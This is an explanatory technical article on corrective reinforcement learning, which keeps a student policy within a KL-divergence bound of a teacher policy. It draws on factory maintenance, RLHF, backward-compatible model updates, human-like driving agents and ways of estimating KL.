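# Training a reinforcement-learning student to improve its reward while staying close to a teacher policy

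## What is the student asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its rule for acting to raise the total score. It usually starts from scratch, and the finished rule need not resemble the way people did the job before. But most organisations that might use such a program already have a way of doing the job, and some would rather correct it than replace it, if only because their staff know it. They can require that the new rule, called the student, differ from the existing rule, called the teacher, by no more than a stated amount. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (Nazari, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) posed the problem in this form and named it corrective reinforcement learning.

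One example is a factory's inspection schedule. A device's designers prescribe how to maintain it, but local conditions affect how often it fails, so nobody can guarantee that the schedule suits a given factory. The factory's operators want less downtime with only slight changes to the schedule.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a technician inspects a machine every week and grades its condition from 0 (healthy) to 5 (failed). The grade is the *state*, the situation in which the technician has to decide what to do. The technician can wait, or can service, repair or replace the machine. These four options are the *actions*. What happens next is partly random, and a test problem in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) gives the probabilities. If the technician waits, the machine gets one grade worse with probability 0.35 and otherwise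 stays as it is. Servicing cuts that probability to 0.12. A repair restores the machine to grade 0 with probability 0.75 and otherwise changes nothing, while a replacement always restores it. At these rates, a new machine fails after about 14 weeks on average if the technician always waits, and after about 42 if the technician services it every week.

A state should summarize everything the decision-maker needs to choose well, as Bista explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A single grade may not meet that standard, but it is enough here. *Optimizing Predictive Maintenance in Intelligent Manufacturing* (2025) instead builds the state from streams of sensor readings.

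After each action the student receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the result is better. In a factory the numbers are mostly costs, so the rewards are negative. In the test problem, the weekly running cost depends on the grade, and a service adds 0.4. The costs of the bigger jobs are uncertain. A repair may add 0.5, 1.7 or 2.9, and a replacement may add any whole number from 1 to 6.

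A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The maker's manual is a policy. Suppose it prescribes waiting at grades 0 to 2, servicing at grade 3 and replacing at grades 4 and 5. Every probability is then 0 or 1. A policy can also mix actions, for instance repairing with probability 0.7 and replacing with probability 0.3.

Run a policy for a while, write down the states, actions and rewards in order, and the record is a *trajectory*. The same policy produces different trajectories on different occasions, because the wear is random and the policy may be too. The probability of any one of them is a product of the probabilities along the way, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For a trajectory of two weeks it comes to

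$$\mu(s_0)\times\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\times P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\times\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1).$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action, $\mu$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of the action taken, and $P$ is the probability that the machine then moves to the next state. Under the manual, the probability that a new machine stays at grade 0 in the first week and drops to grade 1 in the second is 1 × 1 × 0.65 × 1 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Training can change only the $\pi$ factors, since the physics of wear determines $P$.

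The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The test problem multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a cost 1,000 weeks away counts for about 37% of the same cost today. The sum matters because waiting costs less than servicing this week but brings the failure closer. Reinforcement learning is meant to increase the *expected return*, written $J(\pi)$, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy can produce, weighted by probability.

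### The problem in one line

Suppose that in this plant a repair costs 0.5 and a replacement costs 6. The manual prescribes replacement at grade 4, but repairing until the repair works takes 1.33 attempts on average and costs about 0.67, excluding running costs. That one line of the manual looks wrong, and the operator (the person or organisation that runs the system) would like to fix it without writing a new manual.

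In words, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all those whose distance from the teacher is at most δ. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi_S}\; J(\pi_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_S,\pi_T)\le\delta.$$

$\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. $D$ measures the distance between two policies and is most often the KL divergence, which compares their probabilities. The operator chooses δ, the deviation bound. Nazari and colleagues minimise an expected cost, which is equivalent to maximising an expected return, as this version does. The teacher stays fixed throughout. This differs from a trust region, which limits how far a single training update may move the student from its previous version, so the reference point changes as the student trains.

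If δ, the maximum allowed distance from the teacher policy, is 0, the student must behave exactly as the teacher does. If δ is so large that it never constrains the student, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and the student may change any of the teacher's behavior.

The student can also choose a policy in between, because a policy consists of probabilities that can shift a little. If the student repairs at grade 4 half the time and replaces the other half, the average cost of returning the machine to grade 0 is about 3.71, again excluding running costs. A random maintenance rule is a strange thing to give a technician, though. Nazari and colleagues found that the constrained optimum was random in most of their experiments, and they consider this a safety and reliability problem that their method has to work around.

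In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a target. The researchers first trained a teacher that had to go around the walls, then let the student leap over some of them, with twice the penalty of an ordinary step. When nothing limited its distance from the teacher, the student settled on a route at a distance of about 0.89. With the limit δ set to 0.3, it found another route at about 0.23. All the paper's experiments use small grids like this one, so the factory schedule is only an illustration and was not tested.

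The teacher is at distance zero from itself, so it always satisfies the distance limit. The best student within that limit therefore has an expected return at least as high as the teacher's, though a training run may stop before reaching that policy. The return also measures only what the written reward includes. For example, if a plant needs to limit noise at night but the reward omits noise, a student can earn a higher return than the teacher and still be worse in practice.

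### What can serve as the teacher

Almost any existing rule for acting can serve as the teacher. The simplest example is a written procedure, and maintenance researchers already start from such rules. Tian and Shone (2026), in *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network*, study one repairer who travels between machines that wear out at random. Their learning method improves on an index heuristic, a simple formula that ranks the options, and uses the heuristic whenever it cannot identify the best action with enough confidence. This fallback is their safeguard, whereas corrective reinforcement learning would limit the student's distance from the teacher.

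An earlier agent can also be the teacher, as in the wall experiment, where the environment changed after the first agent finished training. When current practice depends on people's own judgment, as it does with many clinicians, an engineer can fit a model to records of their past decisions and use that model as the teacher. The teacher can also be a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of writing to continue text.

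The only thing training needs from any teacher is the probability of each action in any state the student visits. Nazari and colleagues add that these queries must take little compute, because there are a great many of them. Records of past decisions can fall short of the first requirement, because they cover only the states that the old policy reached, and a student that departs from that policy will reach others. A model fitted to the records still returns probabilities in those states, but they are extrapolations, so the bound keeps the student close to a guess about what the old policy would have done.

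Using a manual as the teacher raises different problems. Someone must decide before training what the manual would have prescribed in any state it doesn't cover. In the states it does cover, it gives all the probability to one action. If the student's policy uses an action to which the teacher gives zero probability, the KL divergence can be infinite, so no finite δ would permit that policy. Nazari and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the teacher, though this loses some of its information. In one of their experiments, the teacher gives about 98% of the probability to its most likely action. The manual's prescribed action could also get 98%, with the other 2% spread over the remaining three actions.

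### How the task differs from its neighbours

In imitation learning, the student copies the teacher's actions, typically without using a reward. A student that copies the manual perfectly keeps replacing machines at grade 4. In DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that Lambert describes, the student acts by its own policy and then receives the action that an expert policy would have taken in each state.

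Distillation also involves copying, but its purpose is to transfer one model's behaviour to another, often a smaller or simpler one. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), for example, aims to produce an interpretable policy that stays as close as possible to a complex one. In corrective reinforcement learning, the goal is to increase reward, and closeness to the teacher is a constraint. The two can use similar methods, but they differ in whether the student is rewarded for anything besides agreeing with the teacher. Lambert describes recent forms of distillation in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses a language model's agreement with its teacher as the reward.

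Safe reinforcement learning often limits an unwanted outcome, such as the number of breakdowns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) maximises expected reward while keeping expected loss under control. Like a student kept close to its teacher, it starts from a reference policy, in this case a safe one, and caps the ratio between new and old action probabilities. The cap makes it possible to use data from the safe policy to check whether the new one stays within the risk tolerance. A plant that limited only breakdowns could end up with a completely different schedule, as long as machines failed rarely enough. Limiting deviation instead would keep the schedule familiar, with about as many breakdowns as before unless the reward penalised them.

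### The most familiar instance

Most people who know this problem know it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The policy is a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody can write a formula for good text, so developers show people several continuations of the same prompt, ask which is best, and fit a second model that predicts the answers and supplies the reward. They then train the language model to maximize this reward minus a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$, the reward in training was $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid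 x)}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ the student, $\rho$ the starting model, which acts as the teacher, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. On style tasks, with 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's 86% of the time. A run used two million continuations of 24 tokens each, so the teacher had to supply a probability about 48 million times, which a pretrained model can do but a human expert cannot. A penalty of fixed weight discourages deviation but doesn't cap it. In some runs, however, Ziegler and colleagues kept adjusting $\beta$ to hold the distance at a chosen value, which comes close to setting δ. As of 2026, most implementations still include such a penalty, according to Lambert.

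The methods predate the name "corrective". Ziegler and colleagues credit their penalty to work that Jaques and others published in 2017 and 2019, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) lists the names then used for it, "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Nazari and colleagues also used existing methods. They turn the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty per unit of deviation, and call this the standard way to solve such a problem. Their proof that training converges follows earlier proofs. Their contribution is mainly the framing, in which the operator asks for closeness to the current procedure and specifies it with a number. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work that used a teacher to control specific behaviours of a student.

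## Why would an operator want the new policy to stay close to the old one?

Nazari and colleagues say that practitioners distrust a learned policy that departs from their usual procedure and may refuse to adopt it. This is plausible, but they only assert it. They surveyed no operators, and their experiments used only simulated agents. They also remark that an impressive expected return may not be enough evidence to switch a billion-dollar company to a learned policy. This second argument is probably better because it doesn't depend on anyone's habits.

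The examples give different reasons for staying close to the old policy. In one, an autopilot flying the shortest route meets turbulence. Re-planning the flight from scratch might take the plane far off course, but the passengers want a smoother flight that still lands on time. Staying close to the old policy helps here because the reward doesn't penalise lateness, and it would matter less if the designer had added that penalty. The maintenance schedule is a simpler case because the existing policy is already roughly right.

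In the stock-control example, the reason for staying close is simplicity. Classical methods tell a firm how much to order if demand follows, say, a normal distribution, but they often become intractable when demand or costs are messier. Reinforcement learning can still handle these cases, but managers may prefer rules that are simple and intuitive. Limiting the distance from a simple rule doesn't guarantee a simple policy. For example, a policy that reorders when 40 units are left, except on occasions picked by a neural network, is close to a simple rule but isn't simple. What an operator should limit therefore depends on why they want the new policy to stay close.

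### Staff know where the old policy goes wrong

People who work with a system learn when to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to that knowledge when the system improves. Suppose a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. If the developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, the doctor's habit of trusting it on them becomes dangerous.

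*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also describes the game used to test the idea. Workers hired online judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Ignoring the advice guaranteed the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

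Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. Teams did better after the first kind of update, but those whose update introduced new errors did worse than teams whose Marvin never improved, because the players had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

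The payoffs made this result likely. A player who already knew exactly when to trust Marvin could gain at most 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, and one mistaken acceptance cost 16 cents. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens when mistakes cost less.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such harmful updates. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved all six classifiers they tried, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model predicting deaths in hospital, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

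Their remedy is an extra penalty in training:

$$L_c = L(x,y,h_2)+\lambda_c\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L(x,y,h_2).$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $h_1$ is the old model and $h_2$ is the new one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the old model had the right answer $y$ for the case $x$, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda_c=1$, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts double. Up to a point, this extra penalty made the new model more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy. Penalising any difference from the old model's probabilities worked less well, partly because the new model also learned the old one's mistakes.

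This is a problem for corrective reinforcement learning because a KL bound, like the methods that worked less well, penalizes the student for departing from the teacher's bad decisions as well as its good ones. An operator who cares about staff's expectations would rather penalize only new errors. But that is harder here than with a classifier, whose training data contain the right answer for each case, because a maintenance log doesn't show whether replacing the machine in March was right.

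Later work on compatible updates mostly counts errors without considering the people who use the model. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) credits Xie and colleagues with framing the task as a constrained problem, in which the new model's rate of negative flips must stay below a given limit. This is similar to the corrective problem, but it limits new errors instead of distance from the old policy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) instead adapts the penalty to each user. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers, where negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories.

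Larger models still have this problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 gave a regression rate of 22.6%, while the smaller step from Llama 3 to 3.1 gave 6.7% with one of the prompts.

Limiting the KL divergence between versions does not ensure that new errors are rare, although divergence carries some information about them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied a related question, whether they could predict which answers would flip from right to wrong in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Divergence between the versions often helped on harder mathematics and on code, but the new model's own confidence was the better guide on multiple-choice questions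 and simpler mathematics.

Staff may also know too little about the old policy to have formed expectations that an update could upset. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an assistant to spot stalled blood vessels in videos. Afterwards, 72% either disagreed that they knew what types of error it made or were unsure.

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) found little disruption from a large update. The researchers gave 252 people face-recognition searches of American Civil War portraits and switched at random between an old model and a much better one. The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. When asked whether the model had changed since the last search, participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Participants found 63% of the available matches with the new model and 56% with the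 old. The share of their chosen matches that were correct did not change significantly.

These participants had not used the old model before, so this does not replicate the Marvin game. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a site that offered both models. Seven generally preferred the new one, but one enjoyed searching the old model's long lists more because a match might be far down the page. A designer would probably not have thought to include that enjoyment in a reward.

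### A short list of changes is easier to check

Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave interpretability as their reason for staying near the old policy. Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection, and clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers fitted a model of the doses clinicians choose every four hours to the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients. They used this model as the student's starting point, then trained the student with a small learning rate so that each update changed it only slightly. This only loosely constrains the student, because many small updates can add up to a large change and no δ limits the total. The researchers evaluated the result using records and did not test whether clinicians found it easier to interpret.

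An operator may want the new policy to stay close to the old one so that a reviewer who already understands the old policy needs to examine only the differences. But the reviewer has to notice the differences that matter, and people are bad at this without help.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program then proposed a different policy that agreed better with their corrections. One group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another group watched the two policies on the board where their scores differed most. Both groups had been warned that updates can do harm. When the update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly between the policies only 42.0% of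 the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Choosing that board required the true scoring rule. If an operator's reward leaves out noise, a program that looks for the largest difference in reward may never show a noisy night. Solomon and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the updates, so their results don't show whether people judge small changes more accurately than large ones.

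For a reviewer, the useful limit is on how many situations the student handles differently from the teacher. A student that shifts every probability slightly may satisfy a limit on the average change while leaving the reviewer thousands of small changes to check. Nazari and colleagues offer an option that suits the reviewer better, letting the student disagree completely with the teacher in a chosen share of the states it visits without an extreme penalty.

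### The old policy has a record, and the plant can go back to it

The operators of a plant that has run on the same manual for ten years know roughly how bad things get under it, but not under other policies. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) uses distance from past practice as an indicator of how much of a proposed treatment remains untested. This is probably the simplest argument for limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one, and it holds even if the staff would accept any new policy.

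 Zhao also warns that a conservative algorithm is no certificate of clinical safety, because records show what clinicians did without always showing why.

To use the record, an operator would limit how often the student takes actions that the old policy rarely took. The limit should apply in each situation rather than only on average, since a disastrous choice in a rare situation hardly changes an average. Raghu and colleagues did something similar. Their model of how patients respond was less accurate for the mildest and most severe cases, so they left those to the clinicians' policy and used the student only for the cases in between. Two methods of estimating a policy's value from old records gave this blend 12.1 and 12.8, compared with 10.8 and 11.5 for the student alone. The clinicians' recorded average was 9.90. By a third method, all the policies scored almost the same. A single average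 δ can't express this arrangement, which gives the student no freedom where the model is less accurate and considerable freedom elsewhere.

A small change should also be easier to reverse, though this depends more on what the change affects than on how far the probabilities move. If the student repairs machines that the manual would replace, the plant can return to the manual next week, unless it has cancelled its contract for new machines. Going back also has drawbacks for users. In the study of relevance judgments, returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct answers. Sheng and Lu suggest keeping the old model running and sending it the cases where the new one seems likely to fail. An operator who wants a way back would probably do better to keep the old model running and staff in practice before worrying about δ.

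### Some agents have to act among people

In some tasks, behaving as people do is part of doing the job well. Researchers often train driving agents by self-play, in which every car in a simulation follows the same policy. The cars may settle on either side of the road, since a simple reward favours neither. They may also pass much closer to one another than a human driver would tolerate.

The same difficulty arises in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a method that searches for strong moves while a KL penalty keeps it close to a model of human play. They also worked on chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) credit this work with recovering human-like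 play across several games. They add that Diplomacy agents using such a penalty in both search and learning coordinated better with human partners.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) fitted a teacher to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a student by self-play, with a reward for reaching its destination and a small penalty for differing from the teacher. On the training scenes, the average gap between the student's positions and the human driver's was 0.54 with the penalty and 1.32 without it. The penalty lowered the share of cars that reached their goal by about one percentage point.

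To approximate traffic with people in it, they let the policy drive one car while all the others replayed recorded human trips. These are the results on scenes the policies had not met in training:

| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (imitation only) | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play without the penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

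The penalty nearly halved collisions. It helped much less when every car followed the same policy, reducing collisions from 8.9% to 6.4%. This smaller benefit would be expected if the penalty mainly teaches human conventions.

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with far more simulation, about 63 years of driving, and again 30 minutes of human data. The student caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes with recorded traffic, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. A system that mainly imitates, trained on 52 days of human driving, caused collisions in 1.6%. Ten minutes of data was too little, because the student caused fewer collisions than without the penalty but was involved in more overall. Recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the car, so neither study shows how it would interact with real drivers.

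An operator who wants to preserve the old policy's conventions needs a teacher that has those conventions right, even if it is bad at the task. The 2024 teacher, for example, reached its goal less than half the time.

### What closeness costs

A drawback of the bound is that it can preserve the old policy's faults, as Nazari and colleagues show. In one of their grids, the teacher takes a series of square detours on the way to a target straight ahead. The student kept two of the detours under a strict setting and one under a looser setting. It walked straight only when it could ignore the teacher in still more states.

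In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulator, replaying the recorded human actions sends cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because the recordings are imperfect. Their students left the road only 2 to 4% of the time in training scenes, so the reward had overridden much of the teacher's bad steering. But students left the road more often with the penalty than without it, as the table shows, and the same happened in 2026, at 1.4% against 0.6%. The students probably still inherit some of the teacher's bad steering, and they will also keep any fault that doesn't reduce their reward. If someone can identify which of the old decisions were wrong, it makes sense to exempt those from the bound.

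A second difficulty is that some gains need a large change. A country can't move gradually from driving on the left to driving on the right, because a mixture of the two is worse than either. A student under a tight bound will never find this kind of improvement. Nazari and colleagues argue that many real tasks need only a small fix, but they don't count them, and an operator can't know in advance whether theirs is one. The operator can train a second student in simulation without the bound and compare the two. If the second student earns only a little more reward, the operator gives up little by staying close to the old policy. If it earns far more, the operator can consider the large change as a separate project, with its own trials and retraining.

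Finally, a small measured distance may look large to staff. In the plant from the earlier example, a machine under the manual reaches grade 4 about once in 18 weeks, and the technician replaces it. One student follows the manual except at grade 4, where it repairs the machine instead. Another keeps the replacement rule but services machines in good condition (grades 0 to 2) at random, about one week in four. If the manual's prescribed action gets 98% of the probability, as before, both students have a KL divergence from the manual of between 0.35 and 0.4 nats (the unit of that measure), averaged over the weeks each student goes through. The first student is a drastic change for the purchasing department, because orders for new machines stop. The technician may hardly mind that change, but will find the second student's random servicing impossible to learn.

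The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, as with the people who couldn't tell a model that returned 378 faces from one that returned 20. An operator can instead limit quantities that staff notice, such as the number of lines changed in the manual or the number of machines ordered in a year. These counts are harder to train against because they change in jumps, while a KL divergence changes smoothly.

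## How is the distance between two policies measured?

The usual measure, the KL divergence, is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose the teacher is a technician who, on finding a machine at grade 4, replaces it 90% of the time and repairs it 10% of the time. The student does each half the time. When the student repairs, it does something five times as likely under its own policy as under the teacher's (0.5 against 0.1). When it replaces, the ratio is only 0.56 (0.5 against 0.9). The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios:

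$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.51\text{ nats}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. It also reflects how easily an observer can tell the policies apart. If the divergence is 0.51 per decision and the student makes nine decisions, an observer who starts with even odds on which policy made them will typically end up with odds of about 100 to 1 on the student, because 9 × 0.51 is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

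### Forward and reverse

The average above runs over the student's actions. An average over the teacher's actions gives a different number, $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}$, or about 0.37. The usual names are reverse KL for the student's average and forward KL for the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_a\pi_S(a)\ln\frac{\pi_S(a)}{\pi_T(a)}\quad\text{(reverse)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=\sum_a\pi_T(a)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)}\quad\text{(forward)}.$$

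Some papers swap the names "forward" and "reverse". For example, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for the average over the teacher's behaviour. The safe way to tell the two apart is to check which policy's probability multiplies the logarithm.

The two directions differ most when a probability reaches zero. If the student stops repairing, the forward KL contains the term $0.1\ln(0.1/0)$, which is infinite, while the reverse KL is only $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. A forward bound therefore makes the student keep some probability on every action the teacher takes. If the student instead moves 10 percentage points of probability from replacing to waiting, which this teacher never does at grade 4, the forward KL is again about 0.11, but the reverse KL is infinite. A reverse bound therefore keeps the student from taking actions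 the teacher never takes, though it can still drop some that the teacher does take.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the teacher combines several people's habits. Suppose half the clinicians in a hospital give a low dose and half a high one, and the student can only represent doses as a single bell curve. Under forward KL, the curve has to cover both groups, so its most likely dose may be one that neither group would give. Under reverse KL, the curve can center on one group's dose. Nazari and colleagues therefore recommend reverse KL for a student that should adopt the best of the teacher's sub-policies. However, they used forward KL in most of their experiments because it allows actions the teacher would not take, and the choice of KL changed what their students learned.

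When two policies are already close, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes the standard calculation showing that, to second order, the divergences in both directions equal half the variance of the log-ratio. If the student replaces at grade 4 with probability 0.88 instead of the teacher's 0.9, both divergences are about 0.002.

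### A teacher that is always certain

When the teacher is a written manual, a student that gives any nonzero probability to an action the manual doesn't prescribe has an infinite reverse KL. The forward KL is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student chooses the prescribed action, so a student that follows the manual half the time has a forward KL of 0.69 nats. The forward KL also becomes infinite if the student never chooses the prescribed action, which is what the plant wants at grade 4.

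Adding noise to the teacher, as Nazari and colleagues suggest, makes the reverse KL finite. With 2% of noise spread over the other three actions, as before, a student that always repairs at grade 4 has a reverse KL of ln 150, or 5.0 nats. With 0.2% of noise it would be 7.3 nats, and with 20% it would be 2.7. The noise level therefore affects how strict the bound is, and a value of δ means little without it. Spreading the noise equally also treats every departure from the manual the same, so leaving a machine to fail gives the same 5 nats as repairing it. An engineer who knows which departures are sensible could give those a larger share of the 2%.

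Adding noise to the teacher doesn't guarantee a finite forward KL, since the student must still give the prescribed action some probability. A neural network usually does, because the function that turns its outputs into probabilities never returns exactly zero.

### From one decision to a whole run

A run contains many decisions, and each one affects which states come next. To take this into account, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to whole trajectories. Dividing one of these probabilities by the other cancels everything except the policies' own factors, because both policies face the same machine. For a run of $H$ decisions,

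$$\ln\frac{P_S(\tau)}{P_T(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\ln\frac{\pi_S(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $P_S(\tau)$ and $P_T(\tau)$ are the probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under the student and the teacher. Next, average over the student's runs. Whenever a run reaches some state, the student picks its action there with probabilities $\pi_S$, so the average of that step's logarithm is the reverse KL in that state. This gives the chain rule:

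$$\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The divergence between trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states the same identity for text, where the state is everything written so far. The forward version exchanges the policies everywhere, including the one that generates the runs:

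$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Nazari and colleagues give only an inequality. In their Proposition 1, the forward KL between trajectories is at most the expected run length times the per-state KL, averaged over the states the teacher visits. The third line of their proof is still exact and is equivalent to the equation above. The two sides of the proposition are equal if each state's weight is its expected number of visits divided by the expected run length. The paper instead divides by the longest possible run length, which makes the right side too small unless all runs have the same length. For example, if runs last one or three steps with equal probability and the KL between the policies is 0.1 nats in every state, the true divergence is 0.2 nats, but the claimed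 upper bound is about 0.13 nats.

The measured distance depends on whether the average uses the teacher's visits or the student's. Under the manual, a machine almost never reaches grade 5, failure, because the technician replaces it at grade 4. A student that waits at grade 4 will regularly meet failed machines. The forward KL gives almost no weight to what the student does with them, because it averages over the teacher's visits. The reverse KL includes these decisions because it averages over the student's visits, which is a strong argument for using it when an operator wants to know how the new policy will behave in use.

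In practice, Nazari and colleagues also divide each run's sum by the run's length. Their δ of 0.3 in the wall experiment is therefore a limit per step, which adds up to 6 nats over a 20-step run. This makes δ easier to choose, but it also lets a student lower its average by adding steps where it agrees with the teacher. A penalty for every step, as in their grids, discourages this.

### Measuring it on sampled runs

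There are two ways to estimate the divergence from the runs sampled during training. The trajectory-wise estimate adds up the log-ratios of the actions the student took. The per-step estimate uses the KL at each visited state, computed over all the actions the student could have taken there. At grade 4, a single decision contributes +1.61 or −0.59 to the trajectory-wise estimate, depending on the action the student took, and 0.51 to the per-step estimate in either case.

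Nazari and colleagues compared the per-step and trajectory-wise estimates on a two-by-two grid, small enough to compute the exact value. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-left one. With four possible moves and a horizon of four steps, there are 4⁴ = 256 trajectories. They trained a teacher that moves right, left, up and down with probabilities 0.7, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and made a student by adding random numbers to the teacher's network weights. The per-step estimate was very close to the exact value after a single sampled run, while the trajectory-wise estimate was unstable. The results were the same with a linear model and a medium-sized neural network.

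The test is undemanding, though, because the teacher seems to use the same probabilities in every square, so one run is about as informative as another. In a large plant, one run can easily miss the states where the two policies differ.

The training method's estimate of the forward KL is also biased. The forward KL should be averaged over the states the teacher visits, but the method averages it over the states the student visits, because its runs come from the student. Weighting each state by the ratio of the teacher's visit frequency to the student's would remove the bias, but according to the paper, these frequencies are hard to compute even in simple problems. Limiting the unweighted average does not limit either trajectory divergence. It may still suit an operator well, because the average covers the states the new policy will actually reach.

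### What an average hides

A bound of 0.05 nats per step on average reverse KL allows both a student that completely reverses the teacher's behavior at a single step and one that differs slightly at every step. Suppose the first student copies the teacher exactly on 99 steps out of 100, and on the remaining step always takes an action that the teacher takes 1% of the time. Its reverse KL over the run is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which averages 0.046 nats per step. Suppose the second student repairs at grade 4 with probability 0.2 where the teacher does so with probability 0.1, and makes a shift of this size at every step. Its average is 0.044 nats per step.

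Deviations in rarer states are even easier to miss. If a state comes up once in 10,000 steps, and the student always takes an action there that the teacher takes one time in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the deviation adds only 0.0014 to the average. The contribution is small because the state is rare and the logarithm grows slowly.

A worst-case bound requires the divergence to stay below δ in every state. With δ = 0.05, it rules out the reversal and allows the slight change. But an operator who wants the student to repair at grade 4 would have to raise the limit to about 5 nats in every state, which would let the student rewrite the whole manual. A per-state bound solves this by giving each state or group of states its own limit, loose at grade 4 and tight where a mistake is dangerous. Setting those limits takes knowledge of the plant. Sampling alone can't confirm that the student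 satisfies either kind of bound, since the worst state may be one that no sampled run has visited.

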